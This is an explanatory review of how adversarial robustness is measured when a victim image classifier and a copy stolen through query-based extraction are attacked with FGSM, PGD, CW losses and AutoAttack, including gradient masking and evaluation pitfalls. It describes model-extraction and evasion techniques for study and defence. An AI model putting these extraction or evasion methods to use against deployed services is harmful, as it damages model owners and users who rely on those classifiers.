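# Comparing the adversarial robustness of victim and stolen models under FGSM, PGD and other attacks

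## What is being compared when a victim and a stolen model are attacked?

A stolen model is a copy of a machine-learning model made by someone who never saw the original's code or parameters. The copier sends inputs to the original, called the victim model, records its answers, and trains a new model on them. The victim may well be a paid online service. Adversarial examples are a different threat to the same kind of model. They are inputs altered so slightly that a person hardly notices, but the model still gives a wrong answer. Some owners train their models to withstand such inputs. Whether a stolen copy inherits that resistance depends a good deal on how one measures it.

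### Classifiers, losses and gradients

Nearly all of the research concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers $x$, one per pixel and colour channel, usually between 0 and 1. It returns a probability for each of $K$ classes and labels the picture with the most probable class. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters $\theta$, often millions of numbers, which determine how it computes the probabilities from $x$.

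Training needs a score for how wrong an answer is. The common choice is the cross-entropy loss, which for a picture of true class $y$ comes to

$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y(x),$$

where $p_y(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the true class. A probability of 0.99 costs about 0.01; a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. Training computes the gradient of this loss with respect to $\theta$, that is, how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes, and moves the parameters so that the loss falls.

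An attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, $\nabla_x L$. This gradient has one entry per pixel, and the sign of each entry shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel would raise the loss.

### FGSM and PGD

An attacker free to change anything could simply swap the picture for another one, so the exercise needs a limit. The usual one is that no pixel may move by more than ε:

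$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon.$$

The pictures $x'$ that satisfy this condition form the L-infinity ball around $x$, which is shaped like a cube. Attackers also keep every pixel between 0 and 1 so that the result is a valid picture. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) includes this constraint in its definition of the problem.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of why tiny changes do so much damage. It starts from a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values and $m$ is the average size of a weight. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so an ε of 0.03 raises the score by about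 92 times the average weight size. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow et al. argued that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work.

The trick is the Fast Gradient Sign Method, or FGSM:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

FGSM takes a single step, moving each pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. This is the worst change the limit permits for a linear two-class model, but it is a guess for a deep network, because the gradient describes the loss only very close to $x$. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the best possible alteration.

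Projected Gradient Descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and looks at the gradient again after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right).$$

Here $t$ counts the steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the permitted range. The starting point $x^0$ is usually a random point inside the ball, and a thorough attacker restarts from several random points and keeps the most damaging result. PGD-7 means PGD with seven steps.

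*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), for example, uses seven steps of size 2 and an ε of 8 on small colour photographs, with pixel values from 0 to 255 (an ε of about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1). Seven steps in the same direction could move a pixel 14 units, so the projection is needed to keep it within the limit of 8. The number of steps also gives a pixel room to reverse direction when its gradient changes sign.

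Published versions of the formula vary in ways that can mislead. Mądry and his co-authors wrote the gradient at $x$ where they clearly meant the current image $x^t$; *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) has the corrected form. In *Careful What You Wish For*, an early comparison of victims and stolen models, Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) put ε where the step size α belongs. Taken literally, their formula would move every pixel by the full allowance ε at every step, and a reader cannot recover the real step size from it.

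### Accuracy, clean and under attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a model labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the same share after an attack has altered the pictures:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\text{attack}, \epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x'_i) = y_i],$$

where $N$ is the number of test pictures, $f$ the model's label, $x'_i$ the altered version of picture $i$, and the bracket counts 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. The two can lie very far apart. An ordinary network that Mądry and his co-authors trained on handwritten digits had a clean accuracy of 99.2%, and 6.4% under FGSM.

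Accuracy under attack is measured for one attack at one ε. People want to know robust accuracy, the share of pictures for which no permitted change produces an error. No practical attack tries every permitted change, so each gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. An attack may fail because no change would produce an error or because it missed one that would. Some models even have gradients that are unreliable for finding such changes (gradient masking), which is one reason for using fixed sets of attacks such as AutoAttack.

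The result also depends on which model is used to make the altered pictures. In a direct attack, the attacker uses the gradients of the model under test, and so needs its parameters. In a transferred attack, the attacker makes the pictures on a different model. Mądry and colleagues tested one hardened network in both ways, with PGD-7 and the same ε throughout. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean pictures and 50.0% under direct attack. It was 64.2% on pictures made on a second network, trained in the same way from a different random start, and 86.0% on pictures made on a network with ordinary training, only 1.3 points below its clean accuracy. A figure for "accuracy under PGD" therefore means little unless one knows which model supplied the gradients.

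### Adversarial training

The hardened network came out of adversarial training, the standard way of making a classifier resistant. Mądry and colleagues stated it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right].$$

The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the alteration $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The outer part is the problem of finding parameters that keep the average loss low under these alterations, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures and their true labels. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a new batch of training pictures against the current model, then updates the parameters on the altered pictures.

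Goodfellow and colleagues had already done something similar with FGSM, weighting the losses on clean and altered images equally. On handwritten digits, the error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But a model can adapt to the narrow set of images that a one-step attack produces. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples at large ε had no resistance to PGD.

Adversarial training with seven PGD steps requires seven extra gradient computations per update, so it takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training. It also requires a larger network. When Mądry and his co-authors trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave every picture the same label, though they could learn the task well from ordinary pictures. Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on clean pictures. Their wide network for colour photographs reached 95.2% with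 ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training.

### How a model is copied

Copying a model through queries goes by the name of extraction. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, described the procedure that much of the later work follows:

1. Collect a pool of pictures. They need not resemble the victim's training data. One of the victims in *Knockoff Nets* sorted birds into 200 species, and one of the pools was ImageNet, a general collection of 1.2 million photographs whose categories cover about 1% of those species.
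2. Send some of them to the victim, up to a budget of $B$ queries. The copier can draw them at random, or can steer towards kinds of picture on which the victim is confident and the copy still does badly.
3. Record each picture together with the victim's answer. These pairs are the transfer set.
4. Pick an architecture, which may differ from the victim's, and train it to reproduce the recorded answers.

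The original version records soft labels, meaning the victim's probability for every class. The copy's training loss on a picture is then $-\sum_k p_k \log q_k$, where $p_k$ is the victim's probability for class $k$ and $q_k$ is the copy's. A soft label gives more information than the top class alone. For example, the copier can infer from "70% a 3, 30% an 8" that the picture lies near the border between the two digits. Many services return only the top class, called a hard label, and the loss then reduces to $-\log q$ for that class. *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (2023) aims to copy the victim's robustness in this harder setting.

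Orekondy and colleagues made what they called a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for only about 30 dollars. Other extraction methods use a second network to generate the queries instead of drawing them from a pool. According to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), these methods need millions of queries where Knockoff Nets needs thousands. The older, pool-based procedure is still used in experiments, including those in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026).

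None of the four steps refers to ε. The copier trains the new model to match the victim on the pictures in the transfer set. Whether the two models also match in the ball around each picture depends on chance or on whatever they have in common.

The usual measure of a copy's likeness to its victim is agreement, also called fidelity: the share of inputs on which both give the same label, right or wrong. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, wrote it as

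$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\arg\max_k p_k(x) = \arg\max_k q_k(x)\right],$$

where $D$ is the distribution from which the inputs come. In one of the experiments by Khaled and colleagues the victim was right on 96.14% of test pictures, and the copy, after 50,000 queries, on 84.29%; agreement was 84.84%. The last two figures had to be close. Wherever the victim is right, the copy is right exactly when it agrees, so accuracy and agreement can only part company on the 3.86% of pictures that the victim gets wrong.

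A victim and its copy can agree on every test picture and still differ in robustness, so their agreement is very weak evidence that they are equally robust. Suppose each picture is a single pixel, classed as dark or light. The victim's border between the classes is at 0.5 and the copy's is at 0.35. The test set has a dark pixel of 0.2 and a light one of 0.8, and both models classify both pixels correctly, so agreement is 100%. Now suppose an attacker can change each pixel by up to ε = 0.2. The victim still gets both right, because the dark pixel can rise only to 0.4 and the light one can fall only to 0.6. The copy classifies 0.4 as light, so its accuracy under attack is 50%. Jagielski et al. observed that someone who wants a copy for making adversarial examples should care about agreement on altered pictures, which is a different $D$.

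### Two kinds of attack, and two reasons to ask

The literature uses "attack" both for copying a model and for fooling it with adversarial examples. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers, distinguishes "model stealing attacks", which target a model's confidentiality, from "evasion attacks", which use adversarial examples to make it err. "The robustness of the model to attack" could refer to either, so it is safer to call the copying "extraction" and keep "attack" for adversarial examples. The names for the two models also vary. The survey found the victim called a target, oracle or mentor, and the copy called a substitute, surrogate, knockoff, clone or student.

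Jagielski and colleagues divide copiers by motive into thieves and scouts, and robustness matters to each for a different reason. A thief wants a working model without paying to develop it. Adversarial training makes development much more expensive, so if a copy came out robust after some thousands of queries and one ordinary training run, the thief would have acquired the model's most expensive property for almost nothing. The thief therefore cares about the copy's own accuracy under direct attack.

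A scout wants to fool the victim but lacks the parameters to attack it directly. The scout does have the copy's parameters, and so can run PGD on the copy and send the resulting adversarial examples to the victim. This use of stolen models is still a concern, and Wang and Luan (2026) list it in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* among the ways in which one security failure leads to another. The relevant measure is the victim's accuracy under attacks transferred from the copy, which can change quite independently of the thief's measure.

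Most of the evidence on either point comes from four datasets of small images. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels. SVHN contains colour photographs of house numbers, 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain colour photographs of the same size, with CIFAR-10 covering ten classes of animals and vehicles and CIFAR-100 covering a hundred classes. The effect of a given ε depends on the dataset. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so a digit remains readable at ε = 0.3, the limit Mądry and colleagues used for MNIST and about ten times their limit for CIFAR-10. Above 0.5, the test is meaningless on all four datasets because an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

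## Why does measured robustness depend on the attack?

Robust accuracy covers every permitted change to a picture, including the ones nobody has tried:

$$\mathrm{RA}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \min_{\|x'-x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y_i].$$

The minimum is 1 only if the model labels every point in the ball correctly, so one bad point anywhere loses the picture. An attack tries one point per ball, or perhaps a few hundred, which is why its score is only an upper bound:

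$$\mathrm{Acc}(\text{attack}, \epsilon) = \mathrm{RA}(\epsilon) + s.$$

The slack $s$ is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack, but that some other permitted change would have made it misclassify. Nobody observes $s$ directly, so a score of 60% could come from a model with 58% robust accuracy under a strong attack or from a model with zero robust accuracy under a weak one.

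This is awkward for anyone comparing two models. Subtracting the copy's score from the victim's gives

$$(\mathrm{RA}_{\text{victim}} - \mathrm{RA}_{\text{copy}}) + (s_{\text{victim}} - s_{\text{copy}}),$$

and only the first bracket is of interest. Running the same attack on both models does not make the second bracket vanish, because one attack can work well on one network and badly on another.

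Occasionally a mathematical proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, which limits how far a measured figure can be above the true value. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) re-tested an MNIST network whose makers had reported 96.38% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.3. Stronger attacks reduced this to 93.96%. The network also comes with a proof that its robust accuracy is at least 93.32%, so the true value lies between 93.32% and 93.96%, and the original figure was two to three points too high. Such proofs are rare and mostly require a network designed for the purpose, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. For other networks, the only way to tighten the upper bound is to use stronger attacks.

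### How a single step can miss an error

The margin is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, so the model is right when the margin is positive. For example, along the direction FGSM picks, the margin might be +0.6 at the original image, −0.2 when every pixel has moved by 4/255, and +0.3 at 8/255.

FGSM with ε = 8/255 moves to the far end of the allowed range in one step. The margin there is +0.3, so the label is still correct and the image counts as a success for the model. PGD with steps of 2/255 reaches 4/255 after two steps, where the model misclassifies the image. A third step may carry it on to 6/255, but the gradient there points back towards the dip in the margin. A careful attack also keeps the most damaging point it has passed through, so the result does not depend on where the last step lands.

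Other failures follow from the same three numbers. FGSM would have succeeded with ε = 4/255, so it does worse here with a larger ε. PGD with steps of 8/255 would jump to the far end, where the gradient is reversed, then jump back to the start and repeat this forever. PGD with steps of 2/255 would not reach the dip if it stopped after one step.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked an ordinary ImageNet classifier with a one-step method that pushes each image towards the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability. Accuracy rose slightly, from 27.2% to 29.5%, when they doubled the maximum change per pixel (ε) from 8/255 to 16/255. When they took many small steps instead, accuracy was 1.8% at 8/255 and 0.7% at 16/255.

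How quickly do FGSM and PGD part company as ε grows? Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, measured this on photographs from Caltech256, a collection of 256 object categories. For each picture they computed the alteration $\delta$ made by FGSM and the one made by PGD-7, and took the cosine similarity

$$\frac{\delta_{\text{FGSM}} \cdot \delta_{\text{PGD}}}{\|\delta_{\text{FGSM}}\|\,\|\delta_{\text{PGD}}\|},$$

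which is 1 if the two point the same way and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity fell as ε rose, and FGSM also grew weaker relative to PGD, both in the loss it produced and in the errors it caused. At 4/255 and 8/255, the usual sizes for colour photographs, the two were still much alike.

That last result is less reassuring than it sounds, because Zhao and Bagchi used a different network at each ε, trained with FGSM at that ε from already robust parameters. Their curve therefore mixes the effect of ε with the effect of training. Other networks, such as the FGSM-trained ones below, have a very large gap between FGSM and PGD at 8/255.

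### Steps, step sizes and restarts

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 50.0% under PGD-7. Increasing the number of PGD steps to twenty lowered this to 45.8%, a figure that Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) repeated from the original paper in *Fast is better than free*. Croce and Hein measured 44.04% on the released version of the network, using a set of four attacks. PGD-7 had therefore overestimated robustness by nearly six points, even though the network has well-behaved gradients.

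Carlini and colleagues estimated that direct attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, with ε = 8/255 and steps of 1/255, usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though one published case needed a million. They suggest doubling the number of steps to check whether accuracy drops any further. They also reported that ten random starts had been enough in earlier work.

Running PGD for more steps does not make up for a badly chosen step size. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps at seven different step sizes and found that the loss typically levelled off early, below what a better schedule could reach. Their own version, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at fixed points. It halves the step size and resumes from the best point if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. With the cross-entropy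 loss, APGD beat the best of six PGD settings on 32 of 43 networks. The exceptions were mostly networks with misleading gradients, where very large steps happened to work best.

### A saturated loss, and the CW alternative

An attack can also fail because it is climbing the wrong hill. Before a classifier produces probabilities it computes a raw score for each class, called a logit and written $z_k$. The probability $p_k$ is $e^{z_k}$ divided by the sum of $e^{z_j}$ over all classes. In terms of logits, the gradient that FGSM and PGD normally use is

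$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k \left(\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y\right).$$

If the model is nearly certain of the right answer, the probability $p_k$ of every wrong class is close to 0, and all the terms shrink together. With two classes and a gap of 20 between the logits, the only weight $p_k$ is about two billionths, which is still usable because the attack only takes the sign. Multiplying all the logits by ten changes no label, but it widens the gap to 200, and single-precision arithmetic then rounds the weight to exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack doesn't change the pixels and the model appears invulnerable.

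One CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested nearly had this problem. Its clean accuracy was 81.30%. APGD on the cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy only to 79.67%, while other attacks reduced it to about 40%. When they divided the network's logits by a constant, ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy loss also worked.

The CW loss, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, avoids the vanishing weights by working on the logits themselves:

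$$\mathrm{CW}(x,y) = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y.$$

The CW loss is the margin with its sign reversed, so it is positive exactly when the model is wrong. Its gradient is the gradient of the largest incorrect logit minus that of the correct logit, and does not depend on the model's confidence. Multiplying the logits by a constant still scales the loss, and Croce and Hein noted that extreme scaling could in principle defeat it too. They proposed the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR), which divides the CW loss by the difference between the largest and third-largest logits to cancel any such constant.

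Averaged over the 43 networks, accuracy under APGD was 54.00% with the cross-entropy loss, 49.46% with CW and 48.53% with DLR. The choice of loss therefore changed measured accuracy by about five points on average, considerably more than the choice between APGD and a well-tuned PGD. On one network, CW was 21 points weaker than DLR as an attack, and it was never more than 5 points stronger.

Aiming at a particular wrong class can also make an attack stronger. When Kurakin and colleagues attacked their ordinary ImageNet classifier at ε = 16/255, repeatedly pushing images away from the true class reduced accuracy to 25.9%, while pushing them towards the least likely class for the same number of steps reduced it to 0.7%. The second attack did better even though the first has an easier goal in theory, since any misclassification counts as success.

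### Gradient masking

Saturation is one example of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although errors still lie within reach. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked at nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand direct attack. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. Athalye and colleagues sorted the causes into three groups:

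- Shattered gradients do not exist or are wrong. Thermometer encoding, for instance, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A slight change to the pixel usually leaves the row as it was, and the gradient is zero almost everywhere.
- Stochastic gradients come from a model with built-in randomness. One defence switched off a random selection of the network's units on every run, so the gradient from one run was a poor guide to the next.
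- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a picture passes through a very long chain of computation, such as a procedure that "repairs" the picture before the classifier sees it.

Athalye and colleagues found a way around each of these problems. For thermometer encoding, they ran the real encoding forwards but used a smooth stand-in for it when computing the gradient. They handled randomness by averaging the gradient over several runs. They dealt with the long chain in the same way as the encoding, using a smooth stand-in for the whole repair procedure.

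The defence that switched off random units was originally tested against only a single gradient step. Averaging gradients over ten runs reduced its accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031. At the same ε, the new attack reduced the repair procedure's accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%.

Thermometer encoding is the most instructive of the three. Combined with adversarial training, it had a claimed accuracy of 80% at ε = 0.031, compared with roughly 50% for adversarial training alone. The new attack reduced it to 30%, so adding the encoding had raised the claimed accuracy while making the network considerably less robust. Athalye and colleagues blamed the training, which had used adversarial examples from an attack that the encoding weakened, so the network never learned to resist strong ones.

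Nobody has to intend any of this. Training alone can produce masked gradients, and the best-documented case is training on FGSM examples.

### Networks trained on FGSM examples

Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on a mixture of clean images and FGSM examples. Its accuracy was 76.6% on clean images and 88.7% under FGSM at ε = 8/255.

Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the unaltered picture is itself a point in the ball. An attack that raises accuracy is therefore making the pictures easier to classify, and the resulting score does not measure robustness. Kurakin and colleagues called this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient, and its single step alters the picture in a very regular way, so they argued that the network had learned to infer the label from the alteration. Their evidence was that the effect did not appear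 with iterative attacks or with the one-step attack aimed at the least likely class. A second network, trained and tested with that one-step attack, scored 77.3% on clean pictures and 73.4% under attack at 8/255.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes the explanation. It reports label leaking even when the attack never uses the true label, and treats it as a natural result of one-step adversarial training. The paper argues that this training changes the loss function so that, for some small values of ε, a step along the gradient lowers the loss. Under either explanation, FGSM is not a useful test of such a network's robustness.

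Label leaking can also be too small to notice. Kurakin and colleagues revisited the MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3, far fewer than the errors FGSM caused.

In a more drastic failure, called catastrophic overfitting, the network learns to resist FGSM but loses all resistance to PGD. Wong and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with FGSM examples at ε = 8/255, varying how FGSM generated them. They then tested the networks using PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts.

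| Examples used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original picture, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The first two networks differ in accuracy by 0.14 points on clean pictures and by 44 points under PGD. Clean accuracy does not reveal this gap and if anything is misleading, since the network with the highest clean accuracy has no robustness.

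The collapse is sudden. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed it from about the 20th pass through the data to about the 70th, while training on two-step PGD examples prevented it.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) suggests that the random start helps because, combined with clipping, it makes the alteration shorter on average. FGSM relies on the loss being nearly linear between the start and end of its step, and this approximation is more accurate over short distances. The benefit runs out as ε grows. At 16/255, networks trained on FGSM with a random start kept 22.24% accuracy under PGD, against 30.65% for networks trained on PGD-10.

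The starting parameters also matter. Zhao and Bagchi found no collapse at 8/255 when they fine-tuned networks that were already robust, but a network they trained from scratch with FGSM had near-zero accuracy under PGD. An evaluator who knows only that a model had FGSM adversarial training needs to run a stronger attack to tell which case applies.

### AutoAttack

Since every attack has models on which it does badly, Croce and Hein combined four that fail for different reasons. The set is called AutoAttack, and it has no settings for the user to adjust:

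1. APGD on the cross-entropy loss, with 100 steps.
2. APGD on a version of the DLR loss that aims at one wrong class at a time. It tries the nine wrong classes that the model scores highest.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest alteration that changes the label, where PGD looks for the most damaging one within ε. It uses gradients of the logits and also tries nine classes.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 of them, and keeps those that make the model's scores worse.

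AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. Five CIFAR-10 networks from Croce and Hein's tests show why one attack is not enough. Each network is listed here under the first author of the paper that proposed it. All figures are percentages at an ε of about 0.031, and "claimed" is the figure in the original paper.

| Network | Clean | Claimed | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
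|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Chan | 93.79 | 15.5 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |

Pang's network has no robustness, but it appears twice as robust as Mądry's when both are tested only with APGD on cross-entropy. On Xiao's network, FAB caused no errors, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, did the most damage. On Chan's network, FAB and Square Attack both did badly, while APGD with either loss reduced accuracy to almost zero.

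AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of 49 networks without built-in randomness. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them and 30 points for 8. The largest drop was for an MNIST network, from a claimed 64.25% to zero. For the one remaining network, AutoAttack gave an accuracy 0.03 points higher than the original evaluation, which had used PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts.

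AutoAttack has since become a common way to measure robustness. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench listed more than 120 defended models by then. For each model, it gave the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known estimate from any attack. The second figure can be lower because AutoAttack, too, gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Croce and Hein, who introduced AutoAttack, recommended it as a minimum test.

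PGD with a handful of steps remains popular, but it can rank models in the wrong order. Zhao and Bagchi used PGD-10 as their main measure and ran AutoAttack on 1,000 images as a check. Two of their dog-breed classifiers at ε = 4/255 were adapted from the same robust network using PGD examples. They retrained only the last layer of the first, and both the last layer and the bias terms (constants added inside each layer) of the second. The first classifier was more accurate under PGD-10, by 68.96% to 66.93%, but less accurate under AutoAttack, by 52.8% to 56.9%. With 1,000 images, each AutoAttack figure could be off by a point or two, but PGD-10 clearly overestimated robustness more for the first classifier (by about 16 points) than for the second (about 10). The gap between these overestimates was larger than the difference in robustness that PGD-10 was supposed to measure, even though the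 models were closely related, as a victim and its copy would be, and faced the same attack.

### Signs that an attack has failed

An evaluator cannot compute the slack, but some results are impossible for an attack that works properly. Carlini and colleagues and Athalye and colleagues listed several:

- FGSM causes more errors than PGD. PGD has many chances to find what FGSM finds in one, so it has probably got stuck.
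- An attack without gradients, or one transferred from another model, beats the direct attack. A direct attacker could have submitted the very same pictures.
- Random sampling inside the ball turns up errors where the gradient attack found none. Athalye and colleagues suggested trying 100,000 points or more.
- Accuracy stays level or rises as ε grows, even though the larger ball contains the smaller one.
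- Accuracy stays above the level of guessing at a very large ε, such as 0.5.
- Accuracy falls further when the evaluator doubles the number of steps.

Carlini and colleagues advised comparing attacks image by image, because an attack can look stronger on average and still miss many errors that a weaker one finds. They also warned that a worthless defence could pass every check on their list, so the checks can show that a robustness score is too high but cannot confirm that it is right.

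Simple checks catch many overestimates of robustness. "Thermometer Encoding" reports that its network kept 80% accuracy under a direct attack but 67% on adversarial images made using an ordinary adversarially trained network. A direct attack uses the defended network itself, so it should lower accuracy at least as much as a transferred attack. The paper's own results therefore showed that 80% was an overestimate before anyone had built a better attack.

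## How should results from several attacks and perturbation sizes be combined?

Running FGSM and PGD on a victim and its copy gives four accuracy figures at each value of ε. To summarise the figures at a given ε, an evaluator can report each attack separately, average over the attacks, or use the per-image worst case, which counts an image as correct only if every attack fails on it. This choice can determine whether the copy looks less robust than the victim or just as robust.

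### Ten images and two attacks

Suppose both models classify the same ten images correctly, and FGSM and PGD then cause the following errors:

| | FGSM succeeds on | PGD succeeds on | Accuracy, FGSM | Accuracy, PGD | Mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 1–4 | 2–6 | 60% | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| Copy | 1–5 | 1–6 | 50% | 40% | 45% | 40% |

The victim is ten points ahead under each attack, and so also on the mean. In the worst case the two models are equal, because each has a known error within ε of images 1 to 6. The victim looked better only because the two attacks on it missed different images. PGD missed image 1 and FGSM missed images 5 and 6, while on the copy PGD alone found errors for all six.

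If $A$ is the set of attacks and $a(x_i)$ is the picture that attack $a$ makes from image $i$, the worst-case figure is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \min_{a \in A} \mathbf{1}[f(a(x_i)) = y_i].$$

One successful alteration is enough to show that the model is not robust on an image, whichever attack produced it. The worst-case accuracy is therefore the lowest upper bound on robust accuracy that these attacks can support. Adding an attack can lower this bound but never raise it, whereas adding a weak attack can raise the mean. If the evaluator added a third attack that caused no errors, the victim's mean would rise from 55% to 70% and the copy's from 45% to about 63%.

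Carlini and colleagues recommend the per-image figure. They note that it is often very close in practice to the result for the single most damaging attack, though here that attack would instead give 50% for the victim and 40% for the copy. Croce and Hein's results for the networks of Mądry and Xiao show similar closeness, with the most damaging single attack coming within two points of all four combined on each network. The mean over the four attacks is 46.7% for Mądry's network and 43.0% for Xiao's, which makes them look nearly equal, but their worst-case results are more than 25 points apart.

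The mean is useful when attacks arrive with known frequencies. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) point out in *MultiRobustBench* that the expected error is then an average weighted by those frequencies. But an attacker with the model's parameters can try every attack and keep whatever works, so the worst case is the relevant figure for direct attacks.

The main objection to running several attacks on every image is the time it takes. *RoBIC* (2021) argues that running eleven attacks on every test image is too slow for a benchmark meant to cover many models. An evaluator can save some time by dropping each image as soon as one attack succeeds on it, which makes weak models quick to test.

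### Which attacks are worth adding

Adding a second attack lowers worst-case accuracy only if it succeeds on images where the first failed. FGSM should add almost nothing to a well-run PGD, since it is PGD with a single step of size ε. In the example, FGSM adds image 1, which is a reason to check the PGD settings. The Basic Iterative Method, which also appears often in published tables, is PGD without the random start, and Carlini and colleagues advise against running both. A saturated loss or a zero gradient can make all three attacks fail on the same images, so their results are not three independent pieces of evidence.

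Replacing the cross-entropy loss with the CW margin loss helps with saturation. Query-based attacks help with gradient masking because they use only the model's outputs. Some need the output probabilities, such as ZOO, which uses them to estimate the gradient numerically. The Boundary Attack needs only the top label. It starts from an image the model already misclassifies and moves along the class boundary towards the original. Query-based attacks are slow, and Carlini and colleagues say it is not unusual for them to need more than 100,000 queries. They also found that existing query-based attacks did badly against randomized models.

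Adding more attacks to an already varied set helps much less. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) assembled sets of attacks from a larger pool and compared them with AutoAttack on 13 networks. Their largest set used up to 12,000 passes through the model. It beat AutoAttack by an average of 1.5 points when the size of a change was measured with the L2 norm and 0.6 points with the L1 norm, but was 0.2 points weaker under the usual L-infinity limit.

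### Robustness to several norms

L-infinity is the largest change to any one pixel value. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares, and L0 is the number of values changed. Scionis and colleagues used the standard CIFAR-10 limits of 12 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L-infinity.

None of these three balls contains another. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 size of 1.74 and an L1 size of 96, both far over their limits. Changing a single value by 0.4 is within the L1 and L2 limits but nearly 13 times the L-infinity limit. A model can therefore resist one kind of change but not another.

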